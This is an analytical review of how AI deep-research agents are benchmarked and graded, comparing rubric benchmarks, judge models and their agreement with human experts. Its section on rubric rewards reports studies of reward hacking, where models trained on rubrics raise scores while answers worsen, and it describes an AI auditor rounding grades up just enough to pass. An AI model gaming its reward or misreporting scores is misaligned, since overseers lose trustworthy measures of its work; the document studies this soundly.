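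| Agent | ResearchRubrics (strict) | DeepResearch Bench II (GPT-5.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, 2025 | 48.7% | 33.7% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 59.7% | 43.0% |
| Google, 2025 | 61.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemini (Gemini 3.7 Flash), 2026 | 64.9% | 46.7% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.6 Sol), 2026 | 74.2% | 47.2% |
| Claude (Claude Opus 5), 2026 | 72.9% | 48.2% |
| LongCat-DeepResearch, 2026 | 79.8% | 51.4% |

ChatGPT's agent is more than 14 points ahead of OpenAI's older agent on ResearchRubrics but only about four points ahead on DeepResearch Bench II, possibly because better planning and writing help with broad criteria, while matching the facts in a particular article remains difficult. The three commercial agents from 2026 are within 1.5 points of each other on DeepResearch Bench II, so their order there means little. Some of Meituan's ResearchRubrics figures are weaker evidence than others, because it took Claude's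 from an outside source without the individual grades and tested ChatGPT and Gemini only on the questions for which both had completed grades.

Mercor lists a higher best score on DeepResearch Bench II, 56.1%, and Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) report 61.95% for their agent, DuMate-DeepResearch. Neither score belongs in the table unless we know it was obtained under the same conditions. Mercor used 130 of the 132 tasks, and the change of judge alone seems to have lowered the 2025 agents' scores by two to five points.

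The scaffold makes a large difference on both benchmarks. Meituan's previous model scored 60.3% on ResearchRubrics and 33.1% on DeepResearch Bench II when it searched and then wrote the report directly. It scored 71.9% and 48.7% in Meituan's current scaffold, where several planners propose outlines and a critic looks for missing questions before the research begins. Most rubric items measure completeness, which this planning should improve. By contrast, when *Dr.Credit* (2026) gave several recent models the same set of tools, none scored above 58.0% on ResearchRubrics, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.5%.

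Sharma and colleagues had attributed the low scores of 2025 to "fundamental architectural limitations", and cited the scores below 50 on DeepResearch Bench as further evidence. But a score of 50 on that benchmark means matching the reference report, not meeting half the requirements. Their own breakdown by difficulty also suggests a milder problem. They describe "sharp drops" on tasks that need many dependent reasoning steps, but the three agents scored only about three to six points lower on these than on the simplest tasks.

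### Real requests, fixed items and Wikipedia links

For *DRACO*, Perplexity started with 1,000 requests that its research agent had handled badly, judging by users' complaints or a thumbs-down. A language model removed personal details and made the requests broader and more specific. For example, a question about executive pay at Google might become a comparison of Google, Meta and Apple. Perplexity selected 100 tasks from the rewritten requests. Their subjects are closer to what users need than those of most benchmarks, but no user wrote the tasks in their final form.

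Twenty-six specialists, including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts, wrote the 3,934 criteria with help from a language model. The penalties can be much larger than in ResearchRubrics. A report can lose 500 points for a dangerous medical recommendation, but it can gain at most 20 for any single merit. One such mistake will usually bring the score down to zero, so good formatting and extra facts can't make up for it.

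Perplexity's agent came first with 70.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with search and code tools at 59.8%, Google's agent at 59.0% and OpenAI's o3 agent at 52.1%. Perplexity's commercial interest is a reason for caution, but its choices didn't all favour its product. It started from requests that its agent had handled badly, and sent back the rubrics for about 45% of the tasks because its agent scored above 90% on them.

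Other choices may have helped Perplexity. The language model added the kind of context that tends to come with successful results on Perplexity's own service. Perplexity's agent also ran on Opus 4.6, a model from 2026, while OpenAI's agent used one from June 2025. The comparison with Opus 4.6 is more informative because both systems use the same model, so the difference of almost 11 points comes from the rest of the system. The published margins of about 0.3 points cover only repeated grading of the same reports, and scores could vary more if the agents wrote new ones.

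*DEER* (2025) instead applies the same 101 rubric items to every task and checks the claims in a report separately. With fixed items, nobody has to predict what the best answer to each question will contain, and an unexpected finding is less likely to fall outside the rubric. But the items have to be general, so they can cover, for example, whether a report supports its conclusions, but not whether a particular figure is correct. The separate check of claims is meant to catch such errors, though it can't find an important fact that the report leaves out.

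Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) designed *DRBench Pro* to catch such omissions. They start from a Wikipedia article and follow links up to three steps away to build a tree of related subjects. For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 picks ten branches of the tree and writes a research question about their common themes, without listing the chosen subjects. It then turns every link in those branches into a rubric item that checks whether the report covers the relationship between the two linked subjects. The 144 tasks have 44,102 items in total, about 306 per task.

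Each branch can have at most 31 links: one from the starting article, five from there and 25 from those five. Ten full branches give 310 items, so nearly every task is close to the maximum. The number of items therefore comes mainly from the limits that Huang and colleagues set on the tree, and is weak evidence of how many things a reader needs to know.

The tree lets them distinguish two kinds of coverage. Suppose the starting article is about electric cars. One report might follow a chain from batteries to lithium to mining in Chile, while another mentions batteries, charging and taxes without going further. A simple count could give both the same score. Huang and colleagues calculate breadth by giving every branch equal weight, and depth by giving more weight to the branches that the report covers best. If a report skips a link in the middle of a chain, it gets less credit for the links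 beyond it. The overall score for a task is the geometric mean of the two:

$$\text{coverage} = \sqrt{\text{breadth} \times \text{depth}}$$

Claude Opus 5 came first with 57.0%, from an average breadth of 53.1% and depth of 61.9%. The 57.0% is not the share of items it covered. All 16 agents scored higher on depth than breadth, as expected when the calculation favours each report's strongest branches, so the gap doesn't show that Claude Opus 5 is better at depth.

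The judge agreed well with human graders (macro F1 of 0.893), but a reliable judge can't make up for irrelevant items, and a link in Wikipedia often has little to do with the question. The results for Qwen3.8 Max suggest that similarity to the source affects scores here too. The model scored 47.9% when it could search only a stored copy of Wikipedia, and 36.5% with its provider's web search. An agent that reads only Wikipedia is more likely to mention what Wikipedia links to, though the two tests also used different research procedures, which could have contributed to the gap.

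### Rubrics as training rewards

Developers also use rubrics to train research agents. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and training makes higher-reward attempts more likely. For a mathematics problem, the reward can depend on whether the answer is correct. For a report, developers have a judge model grade it against a rubric and use the score as the reward. According to Meituan, OpenAI described training with rubrics when it launched its first research agent in February 2025.

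Training needs far more rubrics than experts could write. *DeepRubric* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) generates them automatically. A language model divides a topic into smaller questions and finds documents that answer them. It then uses the most specific questions to write both the criteria and the research question, so the criteria fit the question and have evidence behind them. This produced about 9,000 pairs of questions and rubrics.

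During training, a small model writes several reports for each question, and a judge model scores every criterion from 0 to 4. The weighted average of these scores makes up half of the reward:

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{rubric}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{citations}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{search}}$$

The other parts depend on whether the model used the required format, supported its claims with citations and searched enough. Training then makes the model more likely to write reports like those that scored above their group's average. The resulting model did about as well as DR Tulu, an earlier model of the same size, but used roughly a thirteenth of the computing time for this stage.

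The choice of rubric affects the results. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) compares several kinds of rubric with the same underlying model. Rubrics written by a model trained with reinforcement learning gave the best results on DeepResearch Bench, ahead of general rubrics written by people and query-specific ones written by GPT-5. However, DeepResearch Bench also uses a judge model for scoring, which might share some preferences with the judge used in training.

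Meituan's training material resembles the tests even more closely. Meituan generates research questions and rubrics from review articles, much as Li and colleagues did, and includes implicit requirements and penalties like those in ResearchRubrics. This differs from training on the test questions, and Meituan describes checks for overlap. But a model can get better at writing reports that score well on rubrics without improving as much at research.

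### When scores rise and answers get worse

There is good evidence of this problem in medicine. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model trained on medical questions, with a strong judge scoring its answers against a rubric. When leading models used the rubric to compare its answers with the untrained model's, they preferred the trained model's on 85.8% of the questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. A better judge wouldn't have solved the problem, because the judge had applied the criteria correctly but the criteria left out things that matter, such as relevance and brevity.

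*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same pattern in medical consultations. Training raised the score for coverage by five points but lowered the score for appropriateness by 28, to less than half its original level. The score used in training improved, and the decline appeared only on criteria that the researchers had kept out of training. Two judge models that saw the answers without a rubric also preferred the untrained model, one in about two-thirds of cases and the other in nearly all.

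When a rubric has more criteria for some aspects of quality than for others, the total score can rise while the scores for some aspects fall. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found this pattern in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* when they divided rubric scores by aspect. Models tended to concentrate on the aspects with the most criteria. About three-quarters of the rubric items in DeepResearch Bench II concern information, so an agent trained on similar rubrics would often find it easier to raise its reward by adding facts than by improving its analysis.

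These experiments used medical, scientific and general chat answers, not long research reports. In the two medical studies, the comparisons without a rubric also came from models, not doctors. The judges may have biases, such as preferring shorter answers, but that wouldn't explain the drop on the criteria kept out of training.

For research reports, the evidence is only indirect. LongCat's agent had the highest overall score of the four that Meituan tested on ResearchRubrics, but it scored 66% for following instructions, compared with 74% for ChatGPT's agent. On Meituan's own benchmark, the two were almost level overall, but LongCat's agent scored 53% for presentation, compared with 75% for ChatGPT's. These results are consistent with a system that covers more but communicates less well, but they don't show that training caused the difference, because the two agents use different models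 and scaffolds.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out some criteria at random during training so that the model can't keep optimising for the same list. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge from a different model family also grades the answers. If the training judge's scores rise faster than the stronger judge's, the model is probably learning to exploit the training judge. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair faulty rubrics before training starts.

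Comparing two judges that use the same rubric can't reveal a problem that the rubric doesn't cover. A more direct test would be to show specialists pairs of reports from the same agent, one from before rubric training and one from after, and ask which they would rather use. The specialists shouldn't see the rubric and would need enough time to check the reports' main claims.

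## ScholarQA-CS2 and DREAM: tests of the graders themselves

Researchers can test a grader by asking experts to judge the same reports and counting how often the grader agrees, or by making a report worse on purpose and checking whether its grade falls. The Allen Institute for AI used expert judgments in a March 2026 study of its own benchmark, ScholarQA-CS2. In February 2026, a team at Amazon used deliberately worsened reports in DREAM, which tested the grading methods of DeepResearch Bench and proposed a replacement.

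### Five annotators and six systems

ScholarQA-CS2 has 200 real questions about computer science. Its judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores each report on four measures and takes the average. Answer recall is the share of the rubric's points that the report covers, and answer relevance is the share of its paragraphs that address the question. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claims beside them, and citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support.

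Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) tested these scores in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* by hiring five annotators, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree. For each question, an annotator spent 45 to 50 minutes reading reports from three of six systems and giving them gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each ranking yields three pairs of reports. There were 600 pairs in all, and two annotators judged every pair.

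The two annotators agreed on 55.0% of the pairs. The grader agreed with the annotators on 51.6%, or 62.4% counting only the pairs on which both annotators agreed. These figures are not directly comparable with the 71% for RACE, the method DeepResearch Bench uses to score reports, because the two studies counted agreement differently. Here there were three possible verdicts, and it counted as a disagreement if one annotator called a tie and the other picked a winner.

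Ties seem to account for most of the disagreement between annotators. Hwang and colleagues say that the annotators' agreement rises to 82.9% if a tie against a win earns half credit. That can't be right, because the annotators disagreed on 45% of pairs, and half credit on all of those would raise agreement to only 77.5%. If Hwang and colleagues actually gave full credit, the annotators chose opposite winners on about 17% of pairs, and on about 28% one chose a winner while the other called a tie.

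The grader ranked whole systems better than single reports. Hwang and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair in the same order and 0 if they reverse half of the pairs. Tau was 0.40 for systems and 0.25 for single reports. For pairs on which the annotators agreed, it was 0.60 and 0.36. As in the RACE study, errors on single reports partly cancel out in the averages.

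Much of the remaining disagreement came from one system, Elicit, which the annotators ranked fifth and the grader ranked second. Without Elicit, the correlation for systems rose to 0.70, and to 1.00 where the annotators agreed. Hwang and colleagues suspect that converting all the reports to one format made Elicit's less readable. They may be right, but leaving out the system with the largest disagreement is bound to raise the correlation, and a perfect match on five systems is modest evidence.

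### One grader, from 43% to 84% agreement

Agreement also depends heavily on which systems' reports the experts compare. Hwang and colleagues recalculated it for different selections of their systems:

| Systems compared | Two experts agree | Grader agrees with experts |
|---|---|---|
| The two best | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| The three best | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| One good, one average, one poor | 64.1% | 71.4% |
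| The best and the worst | 73.1% | 83.7% |

The judge model and the annotators are the same in every row, so a benchmark's makers could report 84% agreement or 43%, depending on whether they included a weak system. The top row may be unusually low because the two best systems both come from the Allen Institute and may write similar reports. The pattern is still plausible, because a grader and an expert are more likely to agree when one report is obviously better.

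This affects how to read the human study behind RACE. The four agents' average scores ranged from about 40 to 49, so some pairs were presumably easy to rank. On the 2026 leaderboard, where less than a point separates the top agents, agreement with experts could be much lower. Later work hasn't always added new human evidence. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reuses the 200 reports and expert scores for part of its test of judge models.

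Changing the judge model did not help much with ScholarQA-CS2. Hwang and colleagues repeated the grading with several judge models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and agreement with the annotators stayed between 51.5% and 57.1%.

### Asking about one measure at a time

An expert's overall preference is also a poor test of any single measure. A grader might assess coverage perfectly and still disagree with an expert who cares more about citations. Hwang and colleagues therefore had annotators judge the reports on each measure directly. The annotators flagged irrelevant paragraphs, rated coverage on a five-point scale and checked the citations for five to eight central claims. This raised the time for three reports to 90 minutes.

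They did this with two levels of expertise. As "near-experts", four annotators chose existing questions in or near their own field. As "deep experts", all five wrote new questions about subjects they knew intimately, often from their own research. The table shows how often the grader's score agreed with the experts' overall preference and with their rating of the same measure:

| Grader's score | Near-experts: preference | Near-experts: same measure | Deep experts: preference | Deep experts: same measure |
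|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all four | 65.0% | 66.7% | 57.3% | 58.7% |
| Answer recall | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Answer relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |

Answer recall, the grader's coverage score, changes the most. It agrees with the experts' overall preferences less often than random guessing would, but it agrees with their coverage ratings on about 60% of pairs. The experts also valued different things. The preferences of one annotator (pseudonym FancyFox) followed that annotator's ratings of relevance and coverage, while WoolyCat's followed relevance and citation recall. If two such annotators prefer different reports, no single grader can agree with both, even though neither is mistaken.

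Asking the judge model narrower questions also helps. In *LiveResearchBench*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025) asked judge models for one rating on a fixed scale, and the ratings agreed with people's less than 60% of the time. The models would miss specific errors and justify a high score with a remark that the report was well written overall. The team switched to checklists, counts of specific errors and side-by-side comparisons.

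Hwang and colleagues conclude that the grader judges more like a near-expert than a deep expert. The evidence is thin. The gap between 65.0% and 57.3% comes from 60 pairs in one group and 75 in the other, so it could easily be due to chance. The two groups also had different questions, and another system replaced Elicit for the deep experts.

A follow-up gives better evidence that expertise matters. The annotators re-examined 151 passages where they had disagreed with the grader about relevance, this time with the grader's reasoning where available. Near-experts switched to the grader's answer more often than deep experts, who tended to call the disagreement subjective. Both groups kept their original answer as the only right one just 15 to 17% of the time.

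The team also tested the rubrics, which a language model compiles by pooling points from existing reports. Annotators ranked these pooled rubrics against rubrics written by people and rubrics a model wrote from memory. The pooled rubrics won 70% of their comparisons, the model's won 40% and the human ones won 28%. However, the instructions defined quality largely as coverage, which favours longer rubrics. A pooled rubric also can't include an important point that all the reports missed.

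### Judges that agree with each other

*LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be careful about trusting a verdict just because several judge models agree on it. The team, which is separate from the makers of FineVerify, recruited 105 people who had written AI papers and matched them to topics they knew. The participants compared pairs of literature reviews, some of them human-written, without knowing who or what had written each one. For each pair, they answered five questions, and could also choose "tie" or "both bad".

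The team then gave 500 of these comparisons to a judge model, Qwen3-235B, and measured how often it agreed with the experts. It also measured agreement between pairs of experts, and between Qwen3-235B and a second judge, DeepSeek-V3.2:

| Question | Judge and expert | Two experts | Two judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature coverage | 58.6% | 83.3% | 78.3% |
| Support for claims | 55.4% | 55.6% | 74.7% |
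| Structure | 59.8% | 63.9% | 74.7% |
| Research suggestions | 62.0% | 55.6% | 73.9% |
| Overall usefulness | 60.6% | 86.1% | 74.7% |

On overall usefulness, the experts mostly agreed with each other, as did the judges, but Qwen3-235B often disagreed with the experts. Its measured agreement with them is somewhat too low because it gets only half credit whenever an expert chooses "tie" or "both bad", but a 25-point gap is hard to explain that way. The two judges probably share preferences that the experts don't, so adding the second judge would not correct the error.

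The results for claims and research suggestions are harder to interpret. The experts agreed with each other only 55.6% of the time, so there was no firm expert view to compare the judges against. The paper's text states that experts agree more than judges do on structure and research suggestions, but its table shows the opposite.

The experts' and Qwen3-235B's rankings differ mainly in where they place the human drafts. The experts ranked these first, and AI systems won only 23.0% of the matches against them that had a clear winner. Qwen3-235B ranked them eighth out of ten. Without the human drafts, the published ratings put the nine AI systems in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.97. A judge like this could be good enough to compare AI systems with each other, but not to find out whether they write better reviews than people.

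Newer judge models agreed more closely with the experts' ranking on overall usefulness. The correlation was 0.47 for Qwen3-235B, 0.77 for GPT-5.4 and 0.81 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Zhao and colleagues raised these to 0.79, 0.95 and 0.98 by showing the judge earlier comparisons, the experts' verdicts on them, and research suggestions from human drafts. Part of that improvement may come from the judge learning to recognise human drafts, which usually win. The team could check this by reporting the correlation for the AI systems alone.

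### What 85% agreement means

Some agreement happens by luck. Two people who toss coins to choose between two reports will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the two raters agree, and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each report in a pair is equally likely to win, RACE's 71% agreement with experts gives a kappa of 0.43, and the 68% agreement between those experts gives 0.37.

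Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, calculated kappa for 21 judge models in June 2026. On MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers that people have compared, judges with about 85% agreement with people had a kappa of about 0.48. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance, but their own formula gives a kappa of 0.78 for 85% agreement if three verdicts are equally likely. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because their 85% leaves out pairs that people had called ties, whereas kappa seems to include them. A kappa of 0.48 would then mean that the judges agreed with people on about 65% of all pairs.

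The same study shows why repeating a test isn't enough. Qwen 3 8B, a small judge model, almost always gave the same verdict when asked again. But it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, even though the testers showed it every pair in both orders. For essay grading, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) similarly found that averaging repeated scores made them more stable but no more accurate. Neither study used research reports, which give a judge far more text to read and more chances to miss something.

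### When people approve a score they have seen

*A Tale of Two Graphs* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), from the team that developed the research agent DualGraph at Microsoft, reports a much more reassuring result. Five annotators with research experience read ten graded reports from DeepResearch Bench and the reference for each. They then saw the judge model's score and reasoning for each of the 254 criteria and marked them "reasonable" or "unreasonable". They chose "reasonable" 1,238 times out of 1,270 (97.5%), and all five did so for 88.6% of the criteria.

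An annotator can find the judge's scores reasonable and still prefer the other report, so the 97.5% figure isn't the rate at which the judge agrees with people. Suppose the judge gives the agent's report 8 for depth and the reference 7. An annotator who would have scored them 7 and 8 might still find the judge's scores reasonable, since each differs by only a point.

The judge's reasoning can also change people's minds. Hwang and colleagues' annotators had already disagreed with their grader, but they rarely stood by their own answer after rereading the passage. People who haven't first formed their own view are probably even easier to persuade. With about 25 criteria per report, approving a plausible explanation also takes much less work than looking for an omission.

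The five annotators in the DualGraph study raised only 32 objections, spread over 29 criteria, so in nearly every case one annotator objected and the other four did not. Their kappa is therefore close to zero, between 0.02 and 0.07. Shi and colleagues report 0.95 on Gwet's AC1, which is less affected when nearly everyone gives the same answer. The low kappa reflects disagreement about which scores were wrong and is not evidence that the scores were wrong.

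Such a study would be more informative if, as a control, the researchers raised or lowered some of the judge's scores by three points, wrote matching explanations and mixed them in with the real ones. If annotators approved 90% of the altered scores, the 97.5% approval rate would be very little evidence that the judge's scores are right. Better still, annotators could write down their own scores before seeing the judge's.

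### Reports that are a year out of date

If experts don't check the facts, both they and the grader can give a high rating to a report that is wrong, so studies of their agreement can miss the error. Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *DREAM* by producing reports with known faults.

For their first test, they chose 20 fast-changing topics, such as the legal status of TikTok in the United States and the leadership of the Catholic Church. An open-source agent wrote three reports on each. One used information up to December 2025. For the other two, the team told the agent to work as if it were January 2025 or January 2024, and removed later pages from its search results. The team then graded all the reports with two of RACE's dimensions and with its own measure, "key-information coverage":

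| Latest information | RACE comprehensiveness | RACE insight | DREAM key information |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 50.02 | 50.54 | 79.35 |
| January 2025 | 50.04 | 48.78 | 44.80 |
| January 2024 | 44.81 | 41.68 | 22.34 |

RACE's comprehensiveness score didn't fall for reports that were almost a year out of date, and its insight score fell by less than two points. Only the reports that were nearly two years old scored much lower.

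Two odd results distort these averages. On the US Strategic Bitcoin Reserve, the January 2025 report scored 79.21 for comprehensiveness, against 48.34 for the current one, although the government only created the reserve in March 2025. Under RACE's formula, 79 means the judge rated the report almost four times as highly as the reference, so something probably went wrong. Without this topic, the January 2025 average for comprehensiveness falls from 50.1 to 48.5. The January 2024 report on Sudan's civil war scored zero on everything, perhaps because the agent failed to produce a report. Without it, the January 2024 averages are 47.2 for comprehensiveness and 43.9 for insight, so the fall is smaller than it looks.

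The results for individual topics are more convincing than the averages. On ten of the 20 topics, the January 2025 report scored higher for comprehensiveness than the current one. On the papacy, for example, the outdated report scored 53.80 and the current one 48.29. Pope Francis died in April 2025, so a report that stops in January would name the wrong pope.

RACE misses this because its judge writes criteria that don't test whether the facts are current. For TikTok, the report must identify the law behind the ban, give the deadline for a sale and discuss the lawsuits. A report from January 2025 can do all of that with a deadline that has since moved. DREAM's checklist requires the report to give the deadline as 23 January 2026 and mention the deal that TikTok's owner signed in December 2025. On that checklist, the current report scored 95.83 and the older ones 50.00 and 16.58.

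DREAM was almost certain to win this test, since its checklist contains facts from 2025 that the older reports couldn't include. The result shows that the checklist works as its makers intended, but not that a report scoring 80 is twice as useful as one scoring 40. The evidence against RACE, however, doesn't depend on DREAM's checklist, and RACE's fault was obvious.

### Faulty reasoning in a fluent report

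The second test was about arguments. Ben Avraham and colleagues took ten questions, including how a price cut would affect sales and how climate change would affect crop yields. For each, they produced a sound report and a faulty one from the same sources. The faulty reports were just as fluent but contained circular arguments, unsupported claims about causes, false comparisons or selective evidence.

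RACE scores were about 9.1% lower on average for the faulty reports, but several faulty reports scored higher than the sound version. DREAM's "reasoning quality" score fell by 40.1% on average. These percentages exaggerate the difference between the two methods, because RACE's formula compresses differences between scores. When a RACE score falls 9%, from 50 to 45.5, the judge has rated the report about 17% lower relative to the reference. The faulty reports that outscored the sound version are a more serious problem, because rescaling the scores would not change the ranking.

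A judge can also notice a fault without lowering the score enough. In *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), an AI auditor reviewed research files with planted flaws and labelled 22 of 23 as critical, but it didn't lower the relevant score as far as its rubric required. In 17 of the 23 cases, it rounded the overall average up just enough to pass. The paper recommends having the model only list the faults and a program calculate the grade from that list.

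Liu and colleagues classified the errors judge models made when grading research reports. They attributed 63.5% to judging by features unrelated to the core of the rubric, 7.7% to overlooking missing or invented references, and another 7.7% to mistaking length and neat formatting for depth.

### Accurate citations for false claims

FACT, the citation check in DeepResearch Bench, compares a statement only with the page it cites, so a report can have perfect citation accuracy and still be full of errors if its sources are outdated, mistaken or dishonest.

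Ben Avraham and colleagues demonstrated this with 15 pairs of claims. Each pair had a true and a false claim on the same subject, each with a page that supported it. One false claim was that engine oil needs changing every 3,000 miles, which was once common advice but doesn't hold for modern cars. The team started with the 15 true claims and gradually replaced them with false ones. FACT's score stayed at about 100%, even when every claim was false. DREAM's "factuality" score, which depends on a separate search for evidence, fell almost in proportion as the share of false claims rose.

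The result for FACT follows from its design. The result for DREAM is weaker evidence, because many of the claims were easy to reject without a search engine, such as that the Earth is flat or that people use only 10% of their brains. The errors that matter in real reports are more often plausible figures that are slightly wrong or out of date.

Some of the "false" claims are also debatable. One is that wider use of electric cars "may" increase emissions because of mining for batteries. Another is that about 46% of bitcoin transactions involve illegal activity, which is paired with the "true" claim that such activity makes up less than 1% of cryptocurrency volume. The first figure is a share of the number of transactions in one currency, and the second is a share of the value of transactions in all cryptocurrencies, so both could be correct for the periods they cover. A good grader would explain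 the difference instead of marking one as false.

Citation checks can be wrong even about whether a page supports a claim. Hwang and colleagues had 15 researchers check 80 claims from ScholarQA-CS2 reports. The researchers agreed with the grader 69% of the time on whether a claim was fully supported. In 85% of the disagreements, the grader accepted a claim that the researcher did not, so the grader's citation scores are probably too high.

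FACT can be too strict. It tests each citation separately, so it can reject both citations in a sentence that combines facts from two pages. DualGraph's citation accuracy was 57.55% under FACT's usual procedure, but 90.51% when Shi and colleagues checked all the citations for a claim together in a sample of 20 cases. The lower figure alone could mislead readers, because many of the citations counted as failures supported part of a sentence.

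### A grader that searches

Ben Avraham and colleagues argue that a grader needs the same abilities as the agent it grades, including search. DREAM's grader starts by researching the question itself, then writes a checklist of key facts and a plan for testing the report's reasoning. To check facts, it picks the report's 30 most important claims and searches for evidence on each. The searches use neutral wording, such as "current inflation rate" instead of "inflation dropped to 2%", so that they don't mainly return pages that agree with the report. A judge model then weighs the passages for and against each claim and labels it supported, partly supported, contradicted or unverifiable. The score is

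$$\text{factuality} = \frac{N_{\text{supported}} + 0.5\,N_{\text{partly}}}{N_{\text{supported}} + N_{\text{partly}} + N_{\text{contradicted}}}$$

This is an improvement, because a grader that relies on memory can't check a claim about last month's court ruling. The approach can also catch false claims that have no citation, which FACT ignores. But the formula leaves out unverifiable claims, so a report with 10 supported claims and 20 that nobody can verify would score 100%.

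The grader's research can also be wrong. Like the agent, the grader might find an outdated page or miss that two sources define a figure differently. In DREAM's own tests of three open-source agents, the best had a factuality score of 58.15. Either that agent's reports were at least partly wrong on a large share of their main claims, or the grader rejected many correct claims. We can't tell which from the published tests, because nobody compared the grader's labels on real reports with specialists' judgments.

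In DREAM's human study, annotators rated the grader's questions for relevance, clarity and whether someone could verify the answer, with average scores of 0.92 and 0.93 out of 1. They also found questions easier to verify when the grader had searched before writing them. This is useful, but like the DualGraph study, it asks people to approve a model's work and doesn't show that experts would give the reports grades similar to the grader's. To check its scores for writing quality, DREAM compared them with RACE's readability scores instead of asking people, although the rest of the paper criticises RACE.

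Searching also makes the grading standard change over time. To satisfy one item on the TikTok checklist, a report must state that about 31 days remain until the deadline, which was true for only a day or so in December 2025. If the grader writes a new checklist each month, agents tested in March and June are graded on different items. If it keeps the old one, DREAM's checklist goes out of date like any other fixed key. Scores can also shift when the judge model changes. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that upgrading a judge to a newer version moved essay scores by up to 13% of the scale.

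Benchmark makers could limit this by grading all the agents in the same week with one checklist, and publishing the checklist with saved copies of the evidence. LiveResearchBench inserts the current date into its tasks, so they at least specify how recent the information should be. But one of its sample checklist items checks only whether the report gives a market size for 2024 and 2025, so a wrong or outdated figure would still pass.

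DREAM's grader is slow and expensive because it has to do its own research for every report. Its makers also chose the topics, planted the errors, designed the grader and ran the comparison. They published the results for every topic, including two where DREAM scored the January 2025 report above the current one. A fairer test would have another team plant small errors in reports from current agents, such as last year's figure or a forecast presented as a result, without telling DREAM's makers what to look for. The test should also include unaltered reports, because a grader that marks down every report would catch all the planted errors.
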